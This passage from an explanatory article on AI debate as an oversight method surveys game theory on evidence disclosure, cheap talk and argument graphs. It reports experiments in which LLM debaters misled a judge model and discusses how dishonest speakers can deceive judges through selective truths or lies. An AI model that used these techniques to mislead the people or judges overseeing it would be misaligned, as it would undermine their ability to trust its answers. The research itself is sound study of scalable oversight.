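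Christiano conceded that the assumption in the second rule is false early in training. Even later, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. If two conflicting answers would both survive a debate of length N, what a judge may conclude is "basically the open research question", in Christiano's words. The rule also doesn't help against a misleading truth revealed in the final turn, such as the power cut.

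## Judges who infer something from which argument was chosen

What a debater leaves out can also be evidence about the facts. If a seller shows a buyer a car's service history and new tyres but never mentions the mileage, the mileage is probably high. The naive judge of feature debate never reasons like this, but a judge who does can sometimes learn much more from the same arguments.

### When all the facts come out

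Suspicion alone can sometimes force an interested party to reveal everything. Suppose a seller can either prove a car's condition, on a scale from 1 to 10, or say nothing. The seller of a 10 proves it, because otherwise the buyer would assume something lower. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller's car is a 9 at most, so the seller of a 9 proves it too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this *unravelling*.

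Unravelling can happen without an opponent. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked what competition between interested parties adds when they can prove what they say. It may add nothing if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. Competition doesn't generally make up for a lack of that sophistication and knowledge, but it can if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because any fact that would change the decision then suits one of them, who will mention it. Similarly, Proposition 9 of Kovařík and Carey states that even a naive judge reaches the truth when either debater has enough turns to reveal everything relevant.

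These results assume that the parties know the facts. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each party can prove what it knows, but the arbitrator can't verify how much that is. Unravelling fails because a party may be silent out of ignorance. The arbitrator's decision then depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

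Suppose a fact is equally likely to favour either party, and that the plaintiff would know it 90% of the time and the defendant 50%. Each party mentions the fact if they know it and it helps their case, and otherwise stays silent. Neither mentions it 10% of the time if it favours the plaintiff, and 50% of the time if it favours the defendant. When both are silent, the chance that it favours the plaintiff is therefore 0.1/0.6, or one in six. Silence counts against the plaintiff, so the burden of proof falls on the party who was more likely to know the fact.

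Competition can also make senders disclose less if presenting evidence is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models senders who each have separate evidence about the same question. Suppose one sender's evidence would raise the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.6, and presenting it costs the equivalent of 0.08. Alone, this sender presents it. If there is a second sender, the first expects any further evidence to move the judge, on average, towards what the first believes to be true. If that would close 30% of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, the first sender gains only 0.07 by speaking, which is less than the cost, and so stays quiet. This happens even if the second sender wants the opposite verdict, and the paper shows that the judge can end up worse off than with one sender. If hiding evidence costs money instead, for example because of fines, competition makes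 each sender disclose more. Without either cost, each sender discloses exactly as much as they would alone.

### Five reports and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, keep the opposed parties and the provable facts, and limit the judge's attention instead. In an example that fits their model, a town must build a school at its north site or its south site, and five independent, equally good reports each recommend one of them. Each report is as likely to favour north as south, and the right choice is the site that at least three reports recommend.

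Alice argues for north and Bob for south. Both have read all five reports, and the judge has read none. A debater can present only reports that favour their own site, and can't misquote them. The judge has time for two reports in all. (With time for three, the judge could ask Alice to present three and rule for her only if she can.)

The reports can come out in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways, or states. A *persuasion rule* determines the winner after each possible exchange. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule under which the wrong site wins in the fewest states.

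If only Alice speaks and the judge accepts any two favourable reports, she wins wrongly in all ten states where exactly two reports favour her. The judge does best by dividing the reports into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requiring two favourable reports from the same group. When at least three reports favour Alice, two of them must be in the same group, so she never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly in only four states, where the only reports favouring her are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

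If the debaters each present one report simultaneously, every rule makes at least five mistakes. One rule that makes exactly five arranges the reports in a circle and decides for Bob if his report is next to Alice's. In ten of the states neither debater has a sure win, so both randomise and each wins half the time, which counts as five mistakes. Hearing both debaters this way is therefore slightly worse than listening to Alice alone.

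An opponent helps when he can respond to what Alice has said. If Alice presents one report and Bob then replies with one, the best rules make only three mistakes. This is one of them:

| Alice's opening report | Replies that lose for Bob | Replies that win for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 5 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |

Suppose reports 2, 3 and 5 favour north, so Alice should win. If she opens with 3, Bob wins by replying with 4. If she opens with 5, he wins by replying with 1 or 4. But if she opens with 2, she wins, because he would need to reply with 3 or 5 and can only present 1 or 4.

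Now suppose reports 1, 3 and 5 favour north. Alice should win again, but she loses whichever report she opens with, because Bob has 2, which answers 1, and 4, which answers 3 or 5. The other two mistakes go in her favour. She wins by opening with 1 if only 1 and 2 favour her, and with 3 if only 3 and 4 do, because in each case she holds the one report Bob needs to answer her.

### Why no reply rule makes fewer than three mistakes

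After any opening, Alice wins only if every report that could beat it favours her. Call those reports, together with the opening itself, a winning set. Alice wins exactly when all the reports in at least one winning set favour her. In the table, the winning sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. No rule can have more than five, one for each opening. Glazer and Rubinstein's proof counts the small ones:

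- If a winning set contains a single report, Alice wins whenever that report favours her. This includes one state where it is her only report and four where she has just one other, which makes five mistakes.
- If three or more winning sets are pairs, each pair gives her a wrong win in the state where only those two reports favour her. That makes at least three mistakes.
- If exactly two are pairs, she has two wrong wins. There are also ten states where exactly three reports favour her, and she should win them all. Each pair wins her at most three of these, and each of the other three winning sets at most one, for a total of nine. She wrongly loses at least one, so there are at least three mistakes.
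- If exactly one is a pair, she has one wrong win and can win at most 3 + 4 = 7 of those ten states, which makes at least four mistakes.
- If none is a pair, she can win at most five of the ten, which makes at least five mistakes.

This minimum depends on what the debaters may present. If they can also present reports that count against them, two reports are enough to avoid every mistake. The five reports are arranged in a circle, so that 1 comes after 5. If Alice presents a report in her favour, Bob must show that one of the next two favours him. If she instead concedes that a report favours Bob, he must show that the one before it or one of the two after it also favours him. Alice lost earlier when reports 1, 3 and 5 favoured her. Under this rule, she concedes report 4, and Bob loses because he needs 3, 5 or 1 and all three favour Alice.

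Glazer and Rubinstein mention another perfect procedure. Alice names three reports without presenting them, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them favours him. This requires presenting only one report, but it lets Alice make claims that may be false.

### Equal evidence, unequal replies

Under the reply table, neither report 1 nor report 3 beats the other, so if Alice opens with one and Bob replies with the other, Alice wins. This violates what Glazer and Rubinstein call the *Debate Consistency Principle*: if argument x wins when y is the reply, then y should not also win when x is the reply.

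Every optimal reply rule violates this principle, even though the principle sounds like common sense when all the arguments are equally good and independent. Five reports form ten pairs, and the principle requires at least one report in each pair to beat the other, so a consistent rule needs at least ten winning replies. A rule that makes only three mistakes has at most eight winning replies, because with more, Alice would need too many reports on her side and would lose too many debates that she should win.

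The unequal treatment works because the judge learns from Bob's choice of report as well as from the report itself. Suppose Alice opens with report 1 and Bob replies with report 3. Reports 2 and 3 are equally good evidence, but Bob would have won with report 2, so it must favour Alice. She now has two reports and he has one, and south is the right choice only if both remaining reports favour him. The chance that north is right is therefore 3/4.

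Glazer and Rubinstein cite a similar result by Fishman and Hagerty about a single speaker who may present only one of several equally informative signals. The best rule ranks the signals in advance. If the speaker presents the third, the judge infers that the first two were unfavourable.

People may already reason a little like these judges. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals. In the scenario, an opponent has just proved that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to prove that it got better in only one of Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

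Students might believe that neighbouring cities really do resemble each other, so Glazer and Rubinstein also asked about weekdays. In this question, an expert has reported which of two TV channels was better on each day, and the opponent cites Tuesday's report. Of 58 students, 69% would rather answer with Wednesday's report than with Thursday's. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* adds a question about a band, in which a friend praises the musician on the far left. About 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician next to him than the one fourth from the left.

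These surveys are only suggestive. The students chose what to say and didn't judge a debate, and a reply about the next musician may simply sound more relevant. Nor does a liking for nearby replies make somebody a good judge. Nobody would hit on the optimal reply table by intuition, and Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that rules one could state in ordinary words do worse:

| Bob's reply must be | States with the wrong winner |
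|---|---|
| As in the numbered table | 3 |
| Next to Alice's report in a row of five | 5 |
| From the same group as Alice's report, with groups of three and two | 7 |
| Above Alice's report in an agreed ranking | 10 |

A judge who can think only in terms of groups would make four mistakes instead of seven by letting Alice speak alone and asking for two reports from the same group.

### Would the judge still follow the rule?

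A judge who announces a rule before the debate may regret it afterwards. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this needn't happen with the reply table. Suppose Alice opens with her lowest-numbered report that Bob can't beat, or her lowest-numbered report if he can beat them all. Bob chooses his replies the same way. When Bob answers 1 with 3, the judge gives north a 3/4 chance of being right and is happy to rule for Alice. When he answers 1 with 2, the judge infers that Alice had no unbeatable opening. Only five states fit this, and north is right in one of them, so the judge is happy to rule for Bob.

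A judge who doesn't announce a rule could end up with a worse one. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another equilibrium that they find particularly natural. Alice opens with her first report in numerical order, and Bob replies with his next one after it. The judge infers which side each skipped report favours, and rules for Alice if she has at least as many as Bob. If only 1 and 2 favour Alice, for example, she opens with 1 and Bob replies with 3. The judge correctly infers that 2 favours her, but knows nothing about 4 and 5, and wrongly picks north. The wrong site wins in seven states, although nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, so the judge has good reason to announce the rule in advance. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) also does this for larger games.

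Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, prove that with one speaker, a yes-or-no decision and finitely many states, for every optimal rule there is an equilibrium in which the judge follows it even without committing to it. But this can depend on a precise balance in the speaker's behavior.

In one example, a TV producer wants a guest with firm views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% have nothing to say, and 30% are pretenders who can sound like either a hawk or a dove. A naive producer who hears a dovish statement rejects the candidate, because only 20% are doves while 30% could be pretending. The same happens with hawkish statements, so the producer turns everybody away and is wrong about 40% of the candidates. A producer who invites anybody who makes either statement is wrong only about the 30% who pretend.

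The naive producer is too suspicious because he forgets that each pretender can make only one of the two statements. If half of the pretenders sound dovish, a candidate who sounds dovish is a real dove with probability 20/35, or 4/7, and the producer should send the invitation. If all of the pretenders sound dovish, the producer would again want to reject any candidate who does.

The theorem fails when there are three possible decisions. Suppose a shop's customers all prefer a refund to an exchange, and an exchange to nothing. Of these customers, 40% should get a refund and have no receipt. The other 60% should get an exchange and have a receipt, which they can show or hide. The shop gains 1 from the right decision, loses 1 from giving a refund when an exchange is right or the reverse, and gets 0 from giving nothing. Its best rule is to offer an exchange to customers who show a receipt and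 nothing to the others. But under that rule, only customers who should get a refund would show no receipt, so the shop would want to give them one. If customers expect the shop to do this, everyone with a receipt hides it. A debate judge who can decline to pick a winner also has three possible decisions, and could likewise be tempted to depart from the best rule.

A judge could also ask questions during the debate. According to *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (2014), this helps only if the questions are unpredictable, because a speaker who can foresee a question can answer it at the start.

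### Feature debate with a less naive judge

Even with one speaker, a judge who ignores how the speaker chose what to reveal can make more errors. In another example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a speaker wants to show that their average rank in two unrelated tasks was in the top half, but can reveal only one of the two ranks. A judge who accepts any rank in the top half is wrong a quarter of the time. If the judge requires a rank in the top third, the error rate falls to a sixth.

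In feature debate, the change can be much larger. In the debate about five coins that all show heads, a naive judge has a belief of 1/4 that all five are heads after the high side lifts three cups. A judge who allows for selection at first has a belief of only 1/16, because the high side could have shown three heads in 16 of the 32 arrangements, and only one of those is all heads. But the low side would have shown tails if there were any. Since it shows none, the judge can rule out the other 15 arrangements, and the belief rises to 1.

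That last step works only if the low side is competent. Suppose that, when at least one coin shows tails, the low side fails to notice 10% of the time. The 15 other arrangements then keep a tenth of their weight, and the judge's belief is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. If the low side fails to notice half the time, the belief is only 0.12, lower than the naive judge's. Kovařík and Carey's debaters know everything, but real AI systems miss things, and a judge has to know how often before inferring much from their silence.

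When the question is instead whether the number of heads is odd, no single coin favours either side, so a debater who leaves a cup down isn't admitting anything. The judge can give that choice a meaning by announcing a rule. The debaters have six arguments for five cups, so the judge can assign three cups to one debater and two to the other, and rule against anyone who leaves an assigned cup down. The honest debater lifts the assigned cups. The opponent either does the same, which lets the judge count the heads, or loses for refusing.

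With the same rule, the judge can settle the hall light example after one argument from each debater. More generally, the rule halves the number of rounds that Proposition 9 requires, because the two debaters now share the work. It also gives the right answer to both questions behind Proposition 10, so that result depends on the judge being naive as well as on the debate being short. But the judge has to know in advance which features are relevant, and on a hard question, finding them is a large part of the debaters' job.

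Stalling is harder to deal with. In the drug trial, the misleading debater raises the power cut whether or not there was a generator, so the judge can infer little about the generator from that objection. If the honest debater doesn't mention a generator, there may not have been one, or the debater may have run out of turns.

The judge may also learn nothing from the debaters' choice of arguments because both sides have plenty to choose from. In the survey where about 600 people are right and 400 wrong, each debater can easily find 100 favourable answers, and could still do so if the numbers were reversed, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2. If the debaters can say anything without proof, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, the judge can't treat a missing message as an admission, because the debater could have sent it whatever the facts were.

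## Rules for picking the winner when evidence is plentiful or cannot be checked

When both debaters have more favourable facts than time to present them, the judge can still find out who has more. Heckett and Conitzer illustrate this with a politician who wants to know whether past minimum-wage rises went together with higher or lower productivity. The politician recognises 200 historical periods in various countries and believes that the minimum wage rose in 40 of them. Two economists, one for a new rise and one against, know the whole record. One can cite 32 of those rises and the other only eight, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32 and has time to check only four cases from each.

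An economist who cites a case that supports the other side loses at once, so both cite cases that support their own. Each can show four, so counting the cases doesn't help the politician decide. But the economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets of four, while the one with eight can choose among only 70. The politician can test for this difference by asking for cases that meet a condition irrelevant to productivity, such as countries whose names have seven letters. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

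### A random ranking

A random ranking is a more thorough version of the same trick. Before the debate, the judge lists every possible set of four cases in random order, once for each economist, and promises that whoever presents the higher-ranked set will win. Each economist does best by presenting the highest-ranked set they can. Between them they have 36,030 sets available, all equally likely to rank highest, and 70 belong to the weaker side. The weaker side therefore wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

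It matters that the judge ranks whole sets. If the judge ranked single cases, and the economist with the highest-ranked case won, the weaker side would win 8 times in 40. Larger sets magnify the difference between the two sides:

| Cases each side shows | Sets for the stronger side | Sets for the weaker side | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
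| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 201,376 | 56 | 0.03% |

A politician who instead checked eight of the 40 cases at random and went with the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. The debate takes the same amount of checking and makes a tenth as many errors, because the economists do most of the searching. The debate also doesn't require the judge to have an accurate prior, because its 0.2% error rate comes from the randomness of the ranking and holds however the 32 and eight cases are spread over history.

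The method is much weaker when the two sides are nearly equal. With 22 cases against 18, the weaker side would win 29% of the time. In the survey where 600 people are right and 400 wrong, a debate with four answers from each side would pick the wrong side 16% of the time, compared with 29% for a random sample of eight answers. Showing 20 answers per side would almost eliminate errors, but there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 20 answers from 600, so no debater could find the highest-ranked set. Holding five debates, with four answers per side and a new ranking each time, would be more practical, and the majority verdict would be wrong about 3% of the time.

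The ranking also measures only how many sets a debater can present. This suits the politician's question, which is about the number of cases. On other questions, a debater with 32 weak points would usually beat one with eight strong ones, and a debater could gain an advantage by splitting one fact into several.

### When the debaters know each other's evidence

The ranking works even if neither economist knows what the other could present, because presenting the highest-ranked set is the best choice anyway. If each economist knows exactly which cases the other has, the judge can do even better. Heckett and Conitzer call the first situation private information and the second common knowledge.

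For each economist, the judge randomly highlights about 0.45% of the sets. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For every possible pair of highlighted sets, one from each side, the judge tosses a coin in advance and announces which would win. If neither economist presents a highlighted set, a coin toss decides the debate.

On average the stronger side has 162 highlighted sets and the weaker side has 0.3. About 73% of the time the weaker side has none, and the stronger side wins with any of its own. If the weaker side has one, each of the 162 has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. If the weaker side has three, each of the 162 beats all three with probability 1/8, so the chance that none does is less than one in a billion. Heckett and Conitzer's general formula bounds the error at 0.000035, and the more exact expression in their proof gives about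 0.0000002.

The stronger side can reliably choose a highlighted set that beats all of the opponent's only if it knows which sets the opponent holds, so the error bound is weaker when that information is private. Let m be the fewest moves that the side that should win ever has, and n the most that the other side ever has. With private information, the ranking keeps the error to n/(m + n) or less, which is about 1% if m is 100 times n. With common knowledge, the error can fall faster than any fixed power of n/m.

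No rule can close this gap in general, because with private information there are debates in which every rule has an error of at least n/(2m). In Heckett and Conitzer's example, the side that should win can always make any of m moves, and the other side can make only n of them, chosen at random. The weaker side picks the move it would make if it had all m, and that move is available to it with probability n/m. If both debaters had all m moves, their chances of winning would add up to 1. Averaged over which debater is the weaker side, the wrong one therefore wins at least n/(2m) of the time.

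With private information, extra options can even hurt the side that should win. In a debate with the rules of rock, paper, scissors, suppose the side that should lose has one of the three moves at random and the other side has only the move that beats it. The side that should win then always does. If that side has all three moves instead, it can no longer infer which move its opponent has, and no rule for picking the winner can bring the error below 1/6.

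### Why a perfect rule is hard to find

Both methods leave some errors. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a debate has a rule with no errors is *NP-complete*. This means a proposed rule is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows an efficient method for NP-complete problems.

The proof starts from a standard NP-complete puzzle: deciding whether variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list, such as "x is true or y is false". Heckett and Conitzer turn any such list into a debate. For each variable, there is a scenario in which debater 1 should win and can say only that the variable is true or that it is false. Under a perfect rule, one of these statements must beat every reply, so in effect the judge chooses a value for the variable. For each condition, there is a scenario in which debater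 2 should win and can do so only by naming a variable whose chosen value satisfies the condition. A perfect rule therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This result concerns arbitrary debates and zero errors, so it doesn't conflict with the simple rules that come very close when one side has far more evidence. A more practical difficulty is that these rules assume both sides move once, simultaneously. A longer debate fits this form if each debater's full plan counts as one move, but the judge sees only what the debaters say. If Alice says "left" and Bob then says "left", the judge can't tell whether Bob was copying Alice or would have said "left" anyway, so no rule can treat those two plans differently. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds still hold under this restriction.

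### When nobody can check the statements

The politician's method depends on being able to check the cases. If the economists could only assert that the evidence favoured them, their statements would be *cheap talk*, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that a speaker can send without penalty whatever the truth is.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. An adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to overestimate it by, say, 0.1. The adviser can't credibly state the exact number, because the listener would expect an exaggeration. The adviser can convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3, which leads the listener to guess 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants the listener to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. The adviser prefers the lower guess when the number is below 0.3 and the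 higher guess when it is above 0.3, and so has no reason to lie.

The same game also has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the adviser's words are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them and guesses 0.5. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the words carry no information and the listener would ignore even carefully chosen ones. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this game to benchmark the honesty of language models, notes that babbling is always an equilibrium.

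A debater is in a worse position than this adviser, because a debater wants to win whatever the truth is. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyzes a speaker who always wants the listener's estimate to be as high as possible. Babbling is then the only equilibrium. If one message led to a higher estimate than another, the speaker would always send it, and the listener would learn nothing from it. More generally, according to *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024), a speaker who cares only about the verdict never strictly prefers to let the truth affect what they say, because a strategy that ignores the truth and sends each message just as often would do equally well.

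Adding an opponent doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that when there are two speakers, one can babble and the listener can ignore them, so the outcome is the same as if the other had spoken alone. Competition has more effect if false reports are costly to make.

### Competitive debate as cheap talk

Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that competitive debate guarantees the judge no improvement. Their judge starts with both debaters' initial answers and reasoning, written X₀, and then reads their messages. Let R₀ be the lowest error rate that the judge could achieve from X₀ alone. Their Proposition 2.4 states that

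min over judges, max over equilibria of P(wrong verdict) = R₀.

The error rate can't be higher than R₀, because the judge can ignore the messages. It can't be lower either. Whatever rule the judge uses, the debaters care only about the verdict, so their payoffs depend on the rule, X₀ and the messages, but not on which answer is true. They therefore have an equilibrium in which their messages don't depend on the truth, and the judge learns nothing from them beyond X₀.

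The words "max over equilibria" mean that the proposition concerns the worst equilibrium for each judge. Better equilibria may exist, and Chen and colleagues accept that other experiments have found competitive debate informative. They rank competitive debate below a collaborative version in which both debaters try to inform the judge, but they evaluate the collaborative version by its best equilibrium and the competitive version by its worst, so the ranking is partly a result of their definitions.

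The most doubtful assumption is that the judge can't check the messages against anything except X₀. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the judge could read the task and the answer under debate. The debaters had to say whether each of 420 answers by GPT-4 contained errors, for example whether a maths problem that GPT-4 had written broke its instructions. The first debater's model also served as the judge. The performance score, out of 100, penalises missed errors more heavily than false alarms.

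GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.1. When they debated competitively with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score fell to 24.9. The judge must have believed misleading arguments, because a judge who ignored the debate as babbling would have kept most of the original accuracy. The choice of judge also had a large effect. Debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 scored 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini was the first debater and judge, and 80.2 when Llama 3.1 took both roles.

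Competitive debates also got worse with more rounds. Chen and colleagues interpret this as accumulating babbling, but a simpler explanation seems to be that a gullible judge heard more misleading arguments. They instructed the models to compete but did not train them to win, so the results are weak evidence about any equilibrium. When instructed to collaborate, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 recovered to 82.1, about the same as GPT-4o-mini alone.

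### An expert, a quack and a judge with a rough idea

Claims that nobody can verify can still be informative if the judge knows a little about the subject. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must choose between two speakers, an expert and a quack. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The expert knows it, and the quack knows nothing about it. Both speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge doesn't. They each send the judge a number at the same time, and each wants only to be picked. The judge wants to pick the expert, and has a private signal that differs from the truth by at most ε, with every error in that range equally likely.

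Suppose the expert is honest, the quack names a random number, and ε is 0.5. A judge whose signal is 0.7 knows that the truth is at least 0.2, so a claim of −0.3 must come from the quack. If both claims fit the signal, each is equally likely to be the expert's, so tossing a coin seems natural.

However, a coin toss gives the quack a reason to pander to the judge's expectations. Claims near the middle fit the judge's signal more often, because the signal itself is more often near the middle. The quack does best by always claiming 0, as the third column shows:

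| Quack's claim | Chance that it fits the signal | Chance of being picked, with coin tosses | Chance of being picked if it fits, under the new rule | Chance of being picked, under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

Pandering can then make the expert dishonest too. If the quack always names a number between −0.2 and 0.2, a judge who realises this will attribute any plausible claim outside that range to the expert. An expert who knows that the truth is 0.1 would be picked 56% of the time if they said so, and at least 80% of the time if they claimed 0.3.

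Hörner and Onuchic's solution is for the judge to favour the more extreme claim, meaning the one further from the middle, when both fit the signal. The probability of picking it rises with its distance from the middle, from 1/2 for a claim of 0 to 1 − ε/3 for a claim of 1 or −1. With ε = 0.5, the probability is 0.63 for a claim of 0.5 and 0.83 for a claim of 1. This exactly compensates for the lower chance that an extreme claim will fit the signal, so the quack does equally well with every claim and has no reason to pander.

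The expert then has no reason to lie, because the truth is the only claim certain to fit the judge's signal. A speaker who doesn't know the truth does equally well with any claim. When both claims fit, the judge considers the two speakers equally likely to be the expert, and so loses nothing by following the rule.

The judge picks the quack with probability ε/2 − ε²/6, which is 33% for ε = 1, 21% for ε = 0.5 and 5% for ε = 0.1. What the judge already knows therefore makes a large difference.

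Hörner and Onuchic apply this to the training of chatbots, where a human rater chooses between an answer from a system that has looked up the facts and one from a system that is guessing. In their model, the rater's choices alone can keep the informed system honest. But the rater must break ties in just the right way, and has no incentive to do so. They cite evidence that real raters favor answers that match their own beliefs. They add that rewarding each system according to how likely the rater thinks it is to be informed would bring pandering back, because two plausible answers would get the same reward.

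The honesty result also holds if the quack has only a blurred version of the expert's information. The proof doesn't cover two speakers with independent imperfect information. More importantly for debate, a misleading debater, unlike the quack, usually knows the truth and could choose a false claim close enough to the truth to fit the judge's signal almost every time.

### Why a longer debate adds nothing

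Hörner and Onuchic have each speaker send one number, and they prove that a longer exchange, even one with questions and rebuttals, cannot reduce the judge's error. If the expert is honest, the judge is right exactly when the quack loses, so the judge and the quack are playing a zero-sum game. Under any set of rules, the quack can claim to be the expert and report numbers as an expert would, so the quack can always win at least as often as in the single exchange.

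The judge can do worse when the speakers take turns than when they speak at the same time, because a quack who speaks second can name a number right next to the expert's, which will nearly always fit the judge's signal too. When ε is below 1/4, taking turns is worse for the judge in every equilibrium with an honest expert.

This result depends on the quack being able to imitate everything an expert might say. In a real debate, a follow-up question might require knowledge that the quack can't fake. Hörner and Onuchic suggest studying debates in which speakers question each other, since an expert may know exactly where the other speaker is ignorant.

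### What the judge has to commit to

The models make different assumptions about what the judge can check and whether the judge has to follow a rule announced in advance.

| Model | What the judge can check | Commitment to a rule | How the truth affects the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovařík and Carey | Revealed features | Assumed | It determines the value of each feature |
| Heckett and Conitzer | Every case presented | Assumed | It determines which cases each side can present |
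| Chen and colleagues | Nothing beyond the initial answers | Allowed, but doesn't prevent babbling | It needn't affect the messages |
| Hörner and Onuchic | Whether a claim is plausible | Unnecessary | It affects the judge's private signal |

Commitment can't replace evidence, since debaters whose statements nobody can check may babble under any rule.

A judge who can check the evidence can fairly easily commit to a rule. A program could compare the two economists' positions in the random ranking and leave the politician only the eight cases to check. The politician would usually be glad to accept the result, since a very high-ranked set probably comes from the side with more sets to choose from. The judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about five reports is also content to follow the announced rule. Hörner and Onuchic's tie-breaking rule is harder to automate because it depends on what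 seems plausible to the judge.

Being able to commit to a rule in advance would help the judge a great deal if the judge could also pick neither speaker. Both speakers know which of them is the expert, so the judge could ask them to name the expert and announce that neither will win if their answers differ. The quack then gains nothing by lying. But once the answers differ, the judge would rather pick one speaker than neither, so the threat works only if the judge can't go back on it.

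## Games in which debaters may assert what they believe to be false

Feature debate leaves out lies because the opponent would expose them. This assumes that the opponent knows the truth and has time to state it. Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of AI that models reasoning as an exchange of arguments, have studied debates in which a lie can succeed because the opponent doesn't know enough to refute it.

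### Argument graphs

Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard model in 1995. It turns a debate into a graph, in which each point is an argument and each arrow means that one argument attacks another. The judge decides what to accept from the arrows alone. Suppose people are arguing about a used car:

1. The car got new number plates in March.
2. The repair log shows different number plates, so it belongs to another car.
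3. The gearbox is failing, according to the repair log.
4. The car is reliable, because it passed an inspection.

Argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks 4. Under the *grounded rule*, the judge accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects whatever those arguments attack. The judge then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, rejects whatever it attacks, and repeats this until nothing changes. In this example, the judge accepts 1, rejects 2, accepts 3 and rejects 4. If somebody adds argument 5, which attacks 3 by claiming that the garage has since replaced the gearbox, the judge accepts 5, rejects 3 and accepts 4. If two arguments attack each other and have no other attackers, the judge leaves both undecided.

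A set S *defends* an argument if members of S attack every argument that attacks it, and F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The judge starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the result stops changing. With the first four arguments, F(∅) = {1}, F({1}) = {1, 3} and F({1, 3}) = {1, 3}, so the judge accepts 1 and 3.

### Lies, bullshit and deception

In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada distinguishes three kinds of dishonesty by what the speaker knows. Here, K(p) means "the speaker knows that p is true".

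- A *lie*: the speaker says p, and K(not p).
- *Bullshit*, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: the speaker says p, but neither K(p) nor K(not p).
- *Deception*: the speaker says only true things, but expects the listener to draw a conclusion from them that the speaker knows is wrong.

Caminada's example is a bank with bad mortgage investments. Argument A is that the bank is close to bankruptcy. Argument B, which attacks A, is that the finance minister has promised to rescue the bank. Argument C, which attacks B, is that the state can't afford the rescue. Bob knows all three arguments and Alex knows only A. Bob would be lying if he told Alex that the bank was safe. But he can deceive Alex without lying by mentioning only the minister's promise, which is real, because Alex doesn't know C and would think B defeats A. Alex's claim that the bank is close to bankruptcy is correct, but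 he couldn't defend it against B, so Caminada considers it closer to bullshit than the same claim from Bob.

Deception works because people reason with rules that have exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, will conclude that Tweety can fly. In classical logic, leaving out a premise can keep the listener from reaching a conclusion, but it can't lead them to a wrong one.

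Different payment schemes encourage different kinds of dishonesty. A financial adviser on commission wants the client to buy a particular product, and so has a reason to lie or deceive. An adviser who charges by the hour doesn't care what the client buys but has to seem knowledgeable, and so has a reason to bullshit. A debater has both reasons, because winning requires convincing the judge of a particular answer, and the debater has to argue for it even without knowing whether it is true.

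### A trial that an honest prosecutor loses

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) models a debate between two players, each with a private argument graph. One player opens with an argument, and the players then take turns. Each must defeat the opponent's argument with one of their own. They learn from each other's arguments and can reuse them. A player with no reply loses.

*Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) gives the example of a murder trial. The prosecutor argues that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive, and the defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor then cites an eyewitness who saw the suspect that night. The defence objects that it was too dark to see, and an honest prosecutor has no answer to this and loses.

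A dishonest prosecutor replies that it wasn't dark, because the suspect was standing under the light of the victim's apartment, even though the prosecutor knows that this light was broken. If each argument attacks only the one before it, the opening charge stands under the grounded rule whenever the prosecutor makes the last argument. The prosecutor therefore wins by lying unless the defence can answer the lie, for example by showing that the light was broken.

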